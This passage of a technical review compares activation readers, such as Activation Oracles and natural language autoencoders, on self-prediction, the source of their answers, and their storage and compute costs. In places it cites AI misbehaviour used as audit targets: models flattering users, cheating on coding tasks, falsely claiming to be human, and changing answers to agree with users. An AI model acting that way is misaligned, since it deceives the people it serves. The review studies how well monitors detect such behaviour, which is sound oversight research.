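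| Target | Reader | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

A match between reader and target must matter, because Qwen did worse on Llama. The top two rows alone could mean that Qwen is better at such predictions whatever the target, but then it would have done better on Llama too.

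A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that each score is the sum of the reader's general skill, how predictable the target is, and a bonus $m$ when the two are the same model. Writing $S_{LQ}$ for the score when Llama reads Qwen, and so on, the skill and predictability terms cancel in

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{QQ}-S_{LQ}) + (S_{LL}-S_{QL})\big].$$

By this estimate, a model gains 8.4 percentage points from reading itself on activation patching and 16.2 on input ablation. Qwen's advantage in general skill is 1.5 and 9.1 points, respectively. A large part of the 25-point gap on Qwen's input ablations therefore seems to reflect Qwen's skill at the task.

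Models can't make these predictions well without training. Before training, Qwen was entirely correct about its own input ablations only 8.9% of the time. It said that removing the hint would change its answer in 8.6% of cases, but about two-thirds of its answers changed.

Similar coordinates cannot explain the self-reading bonus for input ablation, where there is no vector to translate, and they don't fully explain it for activation patching. When Li and colleagues trained readers without the inserted vector, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes, more than Llama predicted of Qwen's outcomes with the vector. Llama predicted 45.2% of its own outcomes without the vector, more than Qwen predicted of Llama's with it. At least half of the gap between reading oneself and reading the other model therefore remains when the self-reader has no vector.

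A more likely explanation for the input ablation result is that the reader works out its own answer to the question without the hint. That answer is usually the correct prediction when the reader is the target, but another model's answer is correct only where the two models agree. This advantage comes from having the target's weights and doesn't require the reader to observe its own processing.

It also does not rule out a broader version of the similarity explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Song and colleagues that a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and predicts itself best only because it is most similar to itself. Testing this on input ablation would require a close relative, such as Llama-3-8B, as the reader, and Li and colleagues report no such test.

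The closest evidence comes from *Introspective Coupling*, in which Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effect of removing a hint. The labels came from the original model, and a penalty kept the trained model's other behaviour close to the original's. Its behaviour still drifted slightly, so on some questions the correct prediction differed between the two models. On those questions, the trained model's predictions matched its own new behaviour 79% of the time, even though every label described the original's behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the trained model predicted the original's behaviour better than its own.

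Guo and colleagues then looked for the mechanism by swapping activations between pairs of prompts, one layer and token at a time. Swaps that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its prediction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the prediction reuses the computation that produces the answer, and it makes memorisation of the labels unlikely. It doesn't refute Song and colleagues' argument, because a model that predicts other models by working out its own answer will still predict itself best, since no other model agrees with it as closely.

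### Other comparisons

Other researchers, some before Li and colleagues, have compared how well models explain or predict themselves and each other. Most of these comparisons did not use saved activations, so their results are more relevant to the prediction tasks than to feature descriptions.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports the largest advantage for self-reading. The paper trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conversations in a separate role, the observer, and trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data about Qwen. The tests included flattery, cheating on coding tasks and false claims to be human. AUROC is the probability that a reader scores a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The observer averaged 0.907, and the outside models averaged 0.684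 and 0.647.

These outside models are a weak comparison, though. On the test that included made-up code runs and denials of being an AI, they scored between 0.52 and 0.63, depending on the training settings. GLM-5.3, an outside model with no special training, scored 0.995 on the same test from the transcript alone. Detecting those lies evidently doesn't require access to Qwen's weights, so the two trained models must have failed for some other reason. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.828 over all the tests, so the observer's lead over it is smaller, and GLM-5.3 and the observer roughly tied when they reasoned before answering. The experiment also didn't train Qwen to observe the other models.

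Two studies tested models without training them for the task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations of its answers than from explanations by stronger outside models. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which had no private reasoning to draw on. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether text came from a high or low sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Models did no better than chance on either their own text or other models' text, so the test could hardly have revealed an advantage on their own.

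*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges Li and colleagues. It uses the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tests each as a reader of itself and of the other. The method, introduced in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), is to train two models on identical data about one of them and compare how well they predict it. The questions came from real user conversations. For example, a model might misdescribe what a function in a program does, and the reader has to say whether renaming the function's parameters would change the model's description. Each reader trained on 23,944 such examples.

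Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. All four combinations of reader and target came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which received the transcript but no training on the target. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. The advantage of self-reading may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues didn't find it on hint questions with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Or a reader may benefit from being the same model only after it learns how the target generally behaves, which takes more data when the questions are so varied.

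The length of the target's answers may also matter. In Li and colleagues' hint task, the target answers with a single letter, which a reader with the same weights can work out internally before it replies. Karvonen and colleagues ask how often a behaviour appears in free-form responses to an edited prompt, and their readers had to reply with a single "Yes" or "No". A model probably can't compose several such responses internally before producing one word, so having the target's weights would help it less. If this is right, sharing the target's weights should help again when these readers predict effects on very short answers, or when they can write out a trial response before they reply.

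## Whose knowledge does the reader's answer come from?

Suppose a target model processes a sentence about paella, and a reader, given the activations, correctly answers that the dish comes from Spain. The target may have retrieved "Spain" from its own knowledge and encoded it in the activations. But the activations may contain little more than the word "paella". The reader is itself a language model, so it can recover that word and supply the country from its own knowledge. Or it may answer without using the activations, by naming a country that is often the answer to such questions.

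The first case is the only one in which the answer reveals something the target added to its input. The second case is text inversion, which mostly shows an auditor what was in the prompt. All three lead to the same correct answer, so an accuracy score alone can't distinguish them.

### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether the usual benchmarks need activations at all. Millicent Li and colleagues took the six kinds of factual question from Pan and colleagues' tests and gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question. They compared its average accuracy with that of readers that received only activations:

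| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The averages for Llama are equal, but the LatentQA reader did better than the text-only model on the sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on where a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). Its advantage on sports may not come from the target's activations, because the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer and the text-only model had no training in answering briefly. These questions can show whether the activations have lost part of the input, but not whether they contain anything beyond it.

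The same score doesn't prove that the reader works by recovering the text, so Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether it could work that way. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce the target's input from the target's layer-15 activations. Given every token's activations, the copy reproduced new texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. An ordinary Llama then answered the six kinds of question from the reconstructed texts and again averaged 0.64. A version fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions averaged 0.54.

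Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher, with a BLEU score of 13 at best. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Trained readers often make the same kind of mistake, where they get the topic right but a detail wrong. This is at least consistent with them recovering the text imperfectly.

A newer method from Zhao and colleagues is designed to reconstruct the input text from activations, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, then answers the question. On activations from Mistral-Small-24B, this method scored 0.520 with a 0.6-billion-parameter reader. Mistral reading its own activations scored 0.516 as a LatentQA reader and 0.496 as an Activation Oracle. On this benchmark, self-reading therefore had no advantage over text reconstruction by a reader a fortieth of the target's size.

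### Invented people

A better test requires the reader to supply facts that are missing from the text. Millicent Li and colleagues built one called PersonaQA. They invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and fine-tuned a target on made-up biographies and interviews. One of them, Gravos Brixuna, comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. At test time, the target processes only "My name is Gravos Brixuna", and the reader has to name his country or favourite sport.

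By changing which model trained on the biographies, they could compare readers that knew less than the target with readers that knew more. The table gives the range of accuracies over the six attributes:

| Who learned about the invented people? | LatentQA reader | Patchscopes | A reader that reports only the target's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 | Above 0, if the activations contain the facts |
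| Both models | 0.15–0.33 | 0.18–0.47 | Above 0, if the activations contain the facts |
| Only the reader | 0.12–0.45 | 0.24–0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, the target had never encountered these people, so it couldn't supply facts about them. The readers still named the right attributes up to half the time. Training the target on the facts evidently didn't help either reader. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA reader scored 0.27 without that training and 0.24 with it, and Patchscopes scored 0.37 and 0.35.

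The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, since it got 50 to 92% of them right, depending on the attribute, when prompted to complete sentences about the people. But a fact stored in the weights needn't appear in every activation. A target that has just processed someone's name is unlikely to retrieve their favourite board game. The reader was also at a disadvantage because it hadn't been trained on words like "Zephyrball".

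The other two rows come from a larger version of the dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. In the middle row, the reader was trained on 160 of the people and tested on the other 40, so it had learned about the invented world but not necessarily about the individuals in the test. Much of its improvement over the first row may come from learning the short list of possible answers. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the activations may have contained little information to read.

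Another version of the dataset avoids the unfamiliar words. It starts with plausible facts about people with real names, such as Mohammad Aziz, who comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. It then shuffles the facts, so the target learns that Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. On these shuffled facts, the LatentQA reader named the country the target had learned 3% of the time and the original, stereotypical country 94% of the time. The Ministral reader got only 1% of the shuffled countries right, although it got every country right when the facts were plausible.

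Millicent Li and colleagues conclude that the reader relied on its own world knowledge. But fine-tuning probably didn't erase the target's older association between Aziz's name and Pakistan, so the activation may well have contained that stereotype, and the reader might have correctly read it there instead of the new fact. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because reader and target started as the same model and shared the stereotype. In either case, the reader failed to report what the target had learned about Aziz.

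The reader's answer can also come from the question. When the text was about a New Zealand coin and the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the LatentQA reader answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". It wasn't misled when the question suggested the forint more tentatively. Even harmless rewordings of questions lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points on average.

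### Facts that only the target had learned

The readers in these experiments were trained only on questions about role-play. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with Activation Oracles, which were trained on a much wider mix of tasks. The researchers rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people and 500 texts about each, then fine-tuned three open models on it. The oracles were trained only on activations from the models before this fine-tuning, so neither the prompt nor the oracles' training data contained the answers.

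The oracles trained on the full mixture for the open models answered about 14% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

An accuracy of 14% is low, but even the targets' accuracy depended heavily on how the question was asked. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. The oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the targets on the yes/no questions. This is fairly good evidence that the oracles were reading the targets' activations, because stereotypes couldn't help with shuffled facts and "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

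The open-ended result is weaker evidence. The untrained readers lacked practice in both answering and reading activations, so some of the rise from 5% to 14% could come from learning to give short answers that are common among the attributes. A trained oracle with its activations removed would be a better comparison.

The Taboo test from the same paper provides a stronger argument. The 20 targets all received the same prompts, and none of the prompts contained the secret words. A reader that relied only on the prompt and its own knowledge would therefore have the same chance $p(w)$ of naming a word $w$ whichever target it was reading. If it names one word per answer, its average accuracy over the 20 secret words $w_1, \dots, w_{20}$ is

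$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} p(w_i) \le \frac{1}{20} = 5\%,$$

because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The oracle's 21% is well above that limit, so it must have used something that differed between the targets' activations.

The test with encoded instructions is less clear. The prompt contained the instruction in base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. An oracle that recovered the string could in principle decode it without the target's help.

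### The same words in different circumstances

Activation Oracles can evidently read information that the target added, but they may not usually do so. Much of their training is predicting nearby text, which gives them practice in text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* lists this among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, reports results on three tasks in which the nearby text can't provide the answer. The publicly released Qwen3 oracles scored at or near chance on all three. On one of them, the arithmetic test, the oracle kept answering with the same few numbers.

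Another experiment used problems with missing information. For example, the target might be given a swimming pool's length and width, or only its floor area. The researchers collected neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the target's answers both when it had enough information and when it didn't. The oracle gave the same classification for both cases in 53 of 54 comparisons, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

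In the third task, the target had changed its answer to agree with a user but justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished these cases from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.60 (chance is 0.5) when given activations from the whole response. A probe reached 0.77, but only on the examples it had trained on, so it may have memorised them. The task used just 20 prompts, and the activations may not have contained a usable signal.

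The oracles did better at explaining why a model abandons a line of reasoning. About 10% of their answers were both correct and specific. After removing those that another model could have given from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning without changing the tokens that the oracle read. In one case, the target had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and they replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared immediately before the tokens it read. In the 15 edited cases, every correct change of explanation repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

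These tests are small and cover particular oracles, and the paper describes the limitations as fixable. It also reports successes on tasks closer to those used in training. In one 15-question test, the oracle had to choose among four possible reasons for a change of direction. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that received only the text of the same tokens.

### Descriptions that do better than the text

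Qwen3-8B guessed three attributes of documents more accurately from descriptions of its own activations on them than from the text itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder to produce these descriptions and tested three attributes: a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. They removed documents that gave the answer away, then asked Qwen about each attribute in 32 wordings. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

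The reader won this text-only comparison, so it can't have been merely passing on what Qwen could say about the text. But the information was still in the documents, and Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the attributes from them much more accurately than Qwen did. It is also unclear whether the inference came from Qwen's activations. The autoencoder's reader first learned to write descriptions from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that had received the text, so it may have learned from Sonnet to draw conclusions about authors that Qwen doesn't draw.

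Bazzani and Mossing also ran a test whose answer the text alone doesn't reveal. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got that final question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether Qwen then answered correctly. Another model had to predict the result from a description of the activation at the mark. Its performance improved early in the autoencoder's training and then leveled off, and none of their changes to the method helped much.

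One explanation they offer is that activations contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. They cite Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how prompt edits would change a model's behaviour.

### Good reconstructions from false statements

A natural language autoencoder checks each description by rebuilding the activation from it, but a description can pass this check by repeating the text the activation came from. In one experiment, Bazzani and Mossing gave the reader activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. The passages its descriptions copied word for word then averaged 11.2 tokens, up from 2.8. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, explained 64% of the variance in the activation, compared with about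 80% for the full system. Copying can therefore account for most of the system's apparent success at description.

Descriptions can also be almost entirely false. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Claude wrote the summaries from which an autoencoder first learns, but it wrote false statements loosely related to the text instead of the usual sensible guesses about what the target was representing. For example, when the text was about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Training then continued as usual, with rewards for good reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many claims in the resulting descriptions were true of the text.

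| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false claims rebuilt the activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The reward did remove useless text. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to all of Claude's summaries, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The false claims may have survived because they still varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could learn to use.

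A simpler explanation is that a few true words were enough to produce the score. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the final token reached 0.67, so the rest of the description may add very little to the score.

The experiment used a small, older model and relatively little training data. Even the ordinary start gave far worse descriptions than the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, whose claims about themes were true 64% of the time and whose claims about details were true 24% of the time. But the Opus autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61), which is another sign that the reconstruction score is a poor indicator of how many claims are true.

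*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures how well the reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions from false ones. The score for an activation $h$ and a description $c$ is $\cos(\mathrm{AR}(c), h)$, where $\mathrm{AR}(c)$ is the activation that the reconstructor builds from $c$. The right description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim changed, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

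Denamganaï had to assume that the original description was true. Since many claims in such descriptions are false, some comparisons were probably between two false claims, in which case the reconstructor had no reason to prefer the original. The 60.2% may therefore be too low for claims that are true. But the perfect score on the first test is less reassuring, because recovering the topic of a conversation is enough to achieve it.

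Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims directly by adding a judge that scored the descriptions against the text and several likely continuations. Using the judge throughout training mostly made the descriptions vague, but using it only for the last 50 steps made them substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The judge gave no credit for claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. The reward can therefore reduce invented details about the text, but it doesn't train the reader to report what the target model added.

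### What this means for self-readers and separate decoders

A self-reader shares most of the target's knowledge and biases, so when it names a fact stored in the target, it might not have read that fact from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked Qwen3 oracles about subjects that Qwen avoids discussing, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracles revealed some of the suppressed information, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that received the conversation as text did about as well. On some prompts, the oracles revealed more without activations than with them. Training them to answer questions had apparently weakened their own censorship.

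The oracle's answers may still have been correct about Qwen, because the two models were trained on the same data. An auditor might therefore miss the error and take the answers as evidence that a particular activation contained the suppressed facts, when they only show what a model with nearly the same weights has learned.

Self-reading is easier to verify when the target has learned something new. An oracle built from the original chat model has no record of a Taboo variant's secret word, so it can name the word only by reading it from the activations or by guessing. It still shares the original model's associations, which can interfere with the new information, as may have happened with Mohammad Aziz.

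A separate decoder has different knowledge from the target, and a larger one usually has more. Suppose a small target processes the title of an obscure film but hasn't stored the director's name. A large decoder could recover the title from the activation and supply the director from its own parameters. The answer would be correct and would depend on the activation, but an auditor who concluded that the target had stored the director's name would be wrong. The ablations in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* don't exclude this, because removing the activation also removes the title. The same uncertainty applies to what a model represents about itself, since a Llama activation passed through Qwen's upper layers can produce the answer "Qwen".

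Differences in knowledge between the decoder and the target can also make the source of an answer easier to identify. If the two models answer a question differently, and the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activation, it has probably read something from that activation. Millicent Li and colleagues propose a dataset of such disagreements. This test can work for a separate decoder if its translation map is good enough, but not for a self-reader on an unmodified target, since the two models would rarely disagree.

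### Controls that separate the sources

Several controls together can narrow down the source of an answer, though no single one identifies it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends adopting the first control below as standard, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve.

| Control | What the reader receives | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
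| No activation | The question alone | Guessing and the reader's own knowledge |
| Text only | The question and the target's input | How far the text and the reader's knowledge suffice |
| Text plus activation | The same, with the activation added | Whether the activation adds anything to the text |
| Facts only the target learned | Activations from a fine-tuned target | Whether the target's knowledge reaches the answer |
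| Facts only the reader learned | Activations from a target without those facts | How readily the reader supplies its own knowledge |
| Same text, different state | Activations from the same words in different circumstances | Whether the answer follows the target's state |

The first two controls should test both the trained reader and an ordinary copy of its model. Training changes how long a reader's answers are, which answers it tends to give and, in the censorship example, what it will say. An ordinary copy can therefore score lower for reasons unrelated to activations.

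Comparing a reader that receives only activations with a text-only model can also underestimate the reader. Activations may omit details of the input, so the reader could do worse overall even if it sometimes finds something new. Giving the reader both the text and the activations avoids this problem. Denamganaï's argument implies that a reader with both can outperform one with only the text when the text doesn't settle the answer. An auditor testing whether activations help should therefore ask questions that the text doesn't settle, such as what the target would have answered without a hint.

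Fine-tuned facts should use ordinary words, as in the shuffled version of PersonaQA, so that a reader doesn't fail merely because it has never seen the answer. The possible answers should also be numerous or evenly balanced, so that the score expected from guessing is low or at least known. Facts that only the reader has learned can then be used to test whether it is answering from its own knowledge. Activation Oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, as Karvonen and colleagues note, so they will often answer even when there is nothing to read.

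For the last control, Bersia and Gaintseva instructed their fine-tuned models to write controlled or uninformative text before collecting activations from it, so the text itself contains fewer clues to the hidden word. A stricter test would be to swap the activations of two target models that have written the same words, because the text could not then explain a change in the oracle's answer.

When a reader fails one of these tests, a probe can help explain why, provided it is tested on examples it wasn't trained on. If the probe finds the information, the reader either missed it or didn't use it, as happened with the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva trained on models with secrets. If the probe doesn't find it either, the target may not have retrieved the fact while processing that prompt, and a prompt that requires the fact would test the reader more fairly.

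## What does each design cost to store, run and keep up to date?

Tracing the source of a reader's answer takes many questions per activation, so the computation needed for each answer matters. A self-reader adds little memory but needs as much computation per word as the target model. A small separate decoder needs less computation but must be stored as its own model.

### Storing the reader

At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so Qwen3-8B's parameters, about 8.2 billion in total, take up 16.4 GB. A second model of that size adds another 16.4 GB.

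A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ adds $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters to each matrix it adapts. Karvonen and colleagues use rank 64 on all linear layers. In Qwen3-8B, each layer has seven such matrices:

| Matrices in one layer | Widths | Adapter parameters for each |
|---|---|---|
| Attention query and output | 4,096 and 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Attention key and value | 4,096 and 1,024 | 327,680 |
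| Three MLP matrices | 4,096 and 12,288 | 1,048,576 |

That makes 4.85 million parameters per layer and 175 million over 36 layers. The adapter takes 0.35 GB, about 2% of the model's size. The same calculation for the smaller Qwen3-4B gives 132 million parameters, which matches the published size of the LoRA in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. Its own weights fill 141 GB, and a rank-64 adapter has 828 million parameters. An auditor could pair this target with any of three readers:

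| Reader for a 70B target | Extra parameters | Extra memory | Parameters used for each token of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own rank-64 adapter | 0.83 billion | 1.7 GB | 71 billion |
| A full copy | 71 billion | 141 GB | 71 billion |
| Qwen3-4B with a LoRA and a translation map | 4.5 billion | 9 GB | 4.2 billion |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest target model in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* has 34 billion parameters. The paper's translation map has 241 million parameters for vectors of 4,096 numbers, compared with 132 million in the accompanying LoRA. For vectors twice as wide, the map's first matrix doubles in size, bringing the map to about 325 million parameters.

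The self-reading adapter needs the least memory if the target model is loaded anyway. An auditor who works from saved activations doesn't otherwise need to load the target. In that case the 4B decoder takes 9 GB, while the adapter takes 143 GB because it can't run without the target's weights.

Storing 30 translation maps, one for each of ten layers in three models, would take about 14 GB, more than the decoder itself. Giving every map its own LoRA would add another 8 GB. By contrast, an Activation Oracle can read several layers of its target with a single adapter.

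Natural language autoencoders need the most storage. For Llama-3.3-70B, kitft's *NLA Models*, the download page for the released autoencoders, lists a reader of 71 billion parameters and a reconstructor of 47 billion. The reconstructor is smaller because it stops at the layer under study. Together with Llama itself, they take up about 377 GB. An auditor who only wants descriptions can leave out the reconstructor, but then can't check how well the activation can be rebuilt from each description.

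*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev's post about a closely related system, avoids separate full copies of the model by building the reader and the reconstructor as two LoRA adapters on the same base model. With rank-64 adapters on all layers, this would take about 145 GB for Llama-3.3-70B, including the target model.

### Running it

Sharing weights saves memory but not computation. A model uses nearly all its weights to produce each token, at about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). A self-reader on a 70B target therefore performs about 143 billion operations per token, even though training changed only 1% of its parameters, compared with about 8 billion for the 4B decoder.

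The difference in compute per answer is smaller than that factor of 17, because the 4B decoder has a longer prompt to process. If the question and the answer take 20 tokens each, the self-reader processes about 40 tokens, which takes 5.7 trillion operations. The decoder also processes 64 soft tokens, for a total of 104 tokens and 0.9 trillion operations. The decoder is still much faster, because its extra tokens are all in the prompt, which a model can process in parallel, while it has to write its answer one token at a time.

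Both designs must run the target once to get the activations, which takes 14 trillion operations for a 100-token text on the 70B model. With a single question, the total is about 20 trillion for the self-reader and 15 trillion for the separate decoder, so the choice of reader hardly matters. With 100 questions about the same text, the total rises to about 585 trillion for the self-reader and 100 trillion for the decoder.

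Natural language autoencoders write longer answers, one for every activation. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released readers produce 130 tokens per activation on average. For a full-size reader, describing one token therefore takes roughly 130 times as much computation as the target needed to process it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 500 tokens per activation for their own systems, and consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

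An auditor can avoid most of this work by describing fewer tokens. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts that contained prompt injections, lies or hidden words, and trained a simple classifier to predict which positions would yield a description of the threat. The classifier used only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or the assistant's reply. On three of the four datasets, describing only the 5% of positions it ranked highest achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing every position. But each dataset puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and a real attacker could put it elsewhere.

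Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description covers several tokens. With windows of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 625 descriptions. How well this works depends on how many tokens the information spans. In Taboo, the secret word shows up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows made it steadily harder to recover. When the target model had made up a fact, wider windows helped until they extended past the made-up passage. Training the reader on averaged activations reduced the drop in performance at wide windows.

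### One set of weights for target and reader

Software that serves language models to many users can already switch adapters from one request to the next. Suppose a server is processing several requests at once, and request $k$ uses the adapter $B_kA_k$. For each weight matrix, the server computes

$$y_k = W_0x_k + B_kA_kx_k.$$

The server can do the compute-heavy first multiplication for all requests together, and then add each request's own small correction. Only requests to the oracle need the correction, not those to the target. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that $N$ specialised models then need one base model and $N$ adapters in memory, instead of $N$ full models.

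This is common practice outside interpretability. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-8B, the base model of one of the Activation Oracles, with three adapters for customer support, technical writing and structured data. Each request uses one of the three at random, and up to 64 requests run at once. Larger systems keep thousands of adapters in ordinary memory and load them onto the GPU when a request needs them, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). That paper puts a typical adapter at about 1% of the model's size, close to the 1.2% calculated above for a 70B oracle.

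*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* finds that serving different adapters together can slow down responses, and it addresses this by grouping adapters of similar rank on the same server. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, removed each request's adapter partway through the answer and let the base model finish alone. Using custom GPU code, they served up to three times as many requests as vLLM, a widely used serving program, but lost 2.9% in accuracy on average. An activation reader might lose more accuracy, because the base model never learned to answer from injected vectors.

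The server also has to do more for an oracle than for an ordinary adapter, whose requests contain only text. It has to save vectors from the target's run and add them at layer 1 of the oracle's run. Soft tokens are easier to handle because they enter where word embeddings normally do.

Sharing weights fails altogether in some cases:

- The target's weights are closed or held elsewhere. Someone who can only exchange text with a model has no activations to read, so no design works. If the developer hands over saved activations but not the weights, a self-reader is still impossible, but a separate decoder could be trained on those activations and the matching texts. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* already trains from saved activations, although its targets all have public weights.
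- Fine-tuning has changed all of the target's weights. A Taboo model is a small adapter on a chat model, so the server can keep one base model and switch between the Taboo adapter and the oracle's. If the fine-tuned target has a full set of new weights, an oracle built on the original needs the original loaded as well. For a 70B model, that means another 141 GB.
- The reader itself has a full set of new weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 this way, so it needs a second model even though its developer has access to the target's weights.

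### Training the reader

Training a reader takes more memory than running it. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, stores a gradient and two running averages for every trained parameter. At four bytes each, these take about 12 bytes per parameter. Training all of Qwen3-8B would therefore need about 98 GB on top of the 16 GB of weights, too much for one H100 GPU with 80 GB. For a rank-64 adapter, the gradients and averages take only 2 GB, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their 8B and 9B oracles on a single H100.

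The complete training run took about 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma-2-9B. The oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took about 90 H200-hours, spread over four GPUs. That is nine times as many GPU-hours as Qwen3-8B needed, for a model 8.6 times the size, so GPU time per example grew roughly in line with the number of parameters. The comparison isn't exact, because the 70B model ran at 8-bit precision, which halves the memory for its weights.

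*Universal Activation Verbalizer* gives its costs per epoch, one pass through the training data:

| Reader for Gemma-3-12B | Stage 1, GPU-hours per epoch | Stage 2, GPU-hours per epoch | Best validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B itself | 7.1 | 26.5 | 1.600 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 11.6 | 1.659 |

The separate decoder probably costs less mainly because it is a third of the size, which roughly matches the drops in cost by factors of 2.6 and 2.3. The paper attributes the savings to training on saved activations, but a self-reader can learn from those too.

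These figures aren't directly comparable to the 10 hours for the 8B oracle, which cover its whole training. The default recipe for the separate decoder allows up to 16 epochs in the first stage and 10 in the second. Without early stopping, that would take 159 GPU-hours for Qwen3-4B and 379 for Gemma-3-12B reading itself. Even one epoch of each stage takes 14 GPU-hours with the 4B decoder. The default jobs also ran on A100s, which are older and slower than H100s. So for a target of moderate size, a separate decoder doesn't necessarily take less compute to train than an Activation Oracle.

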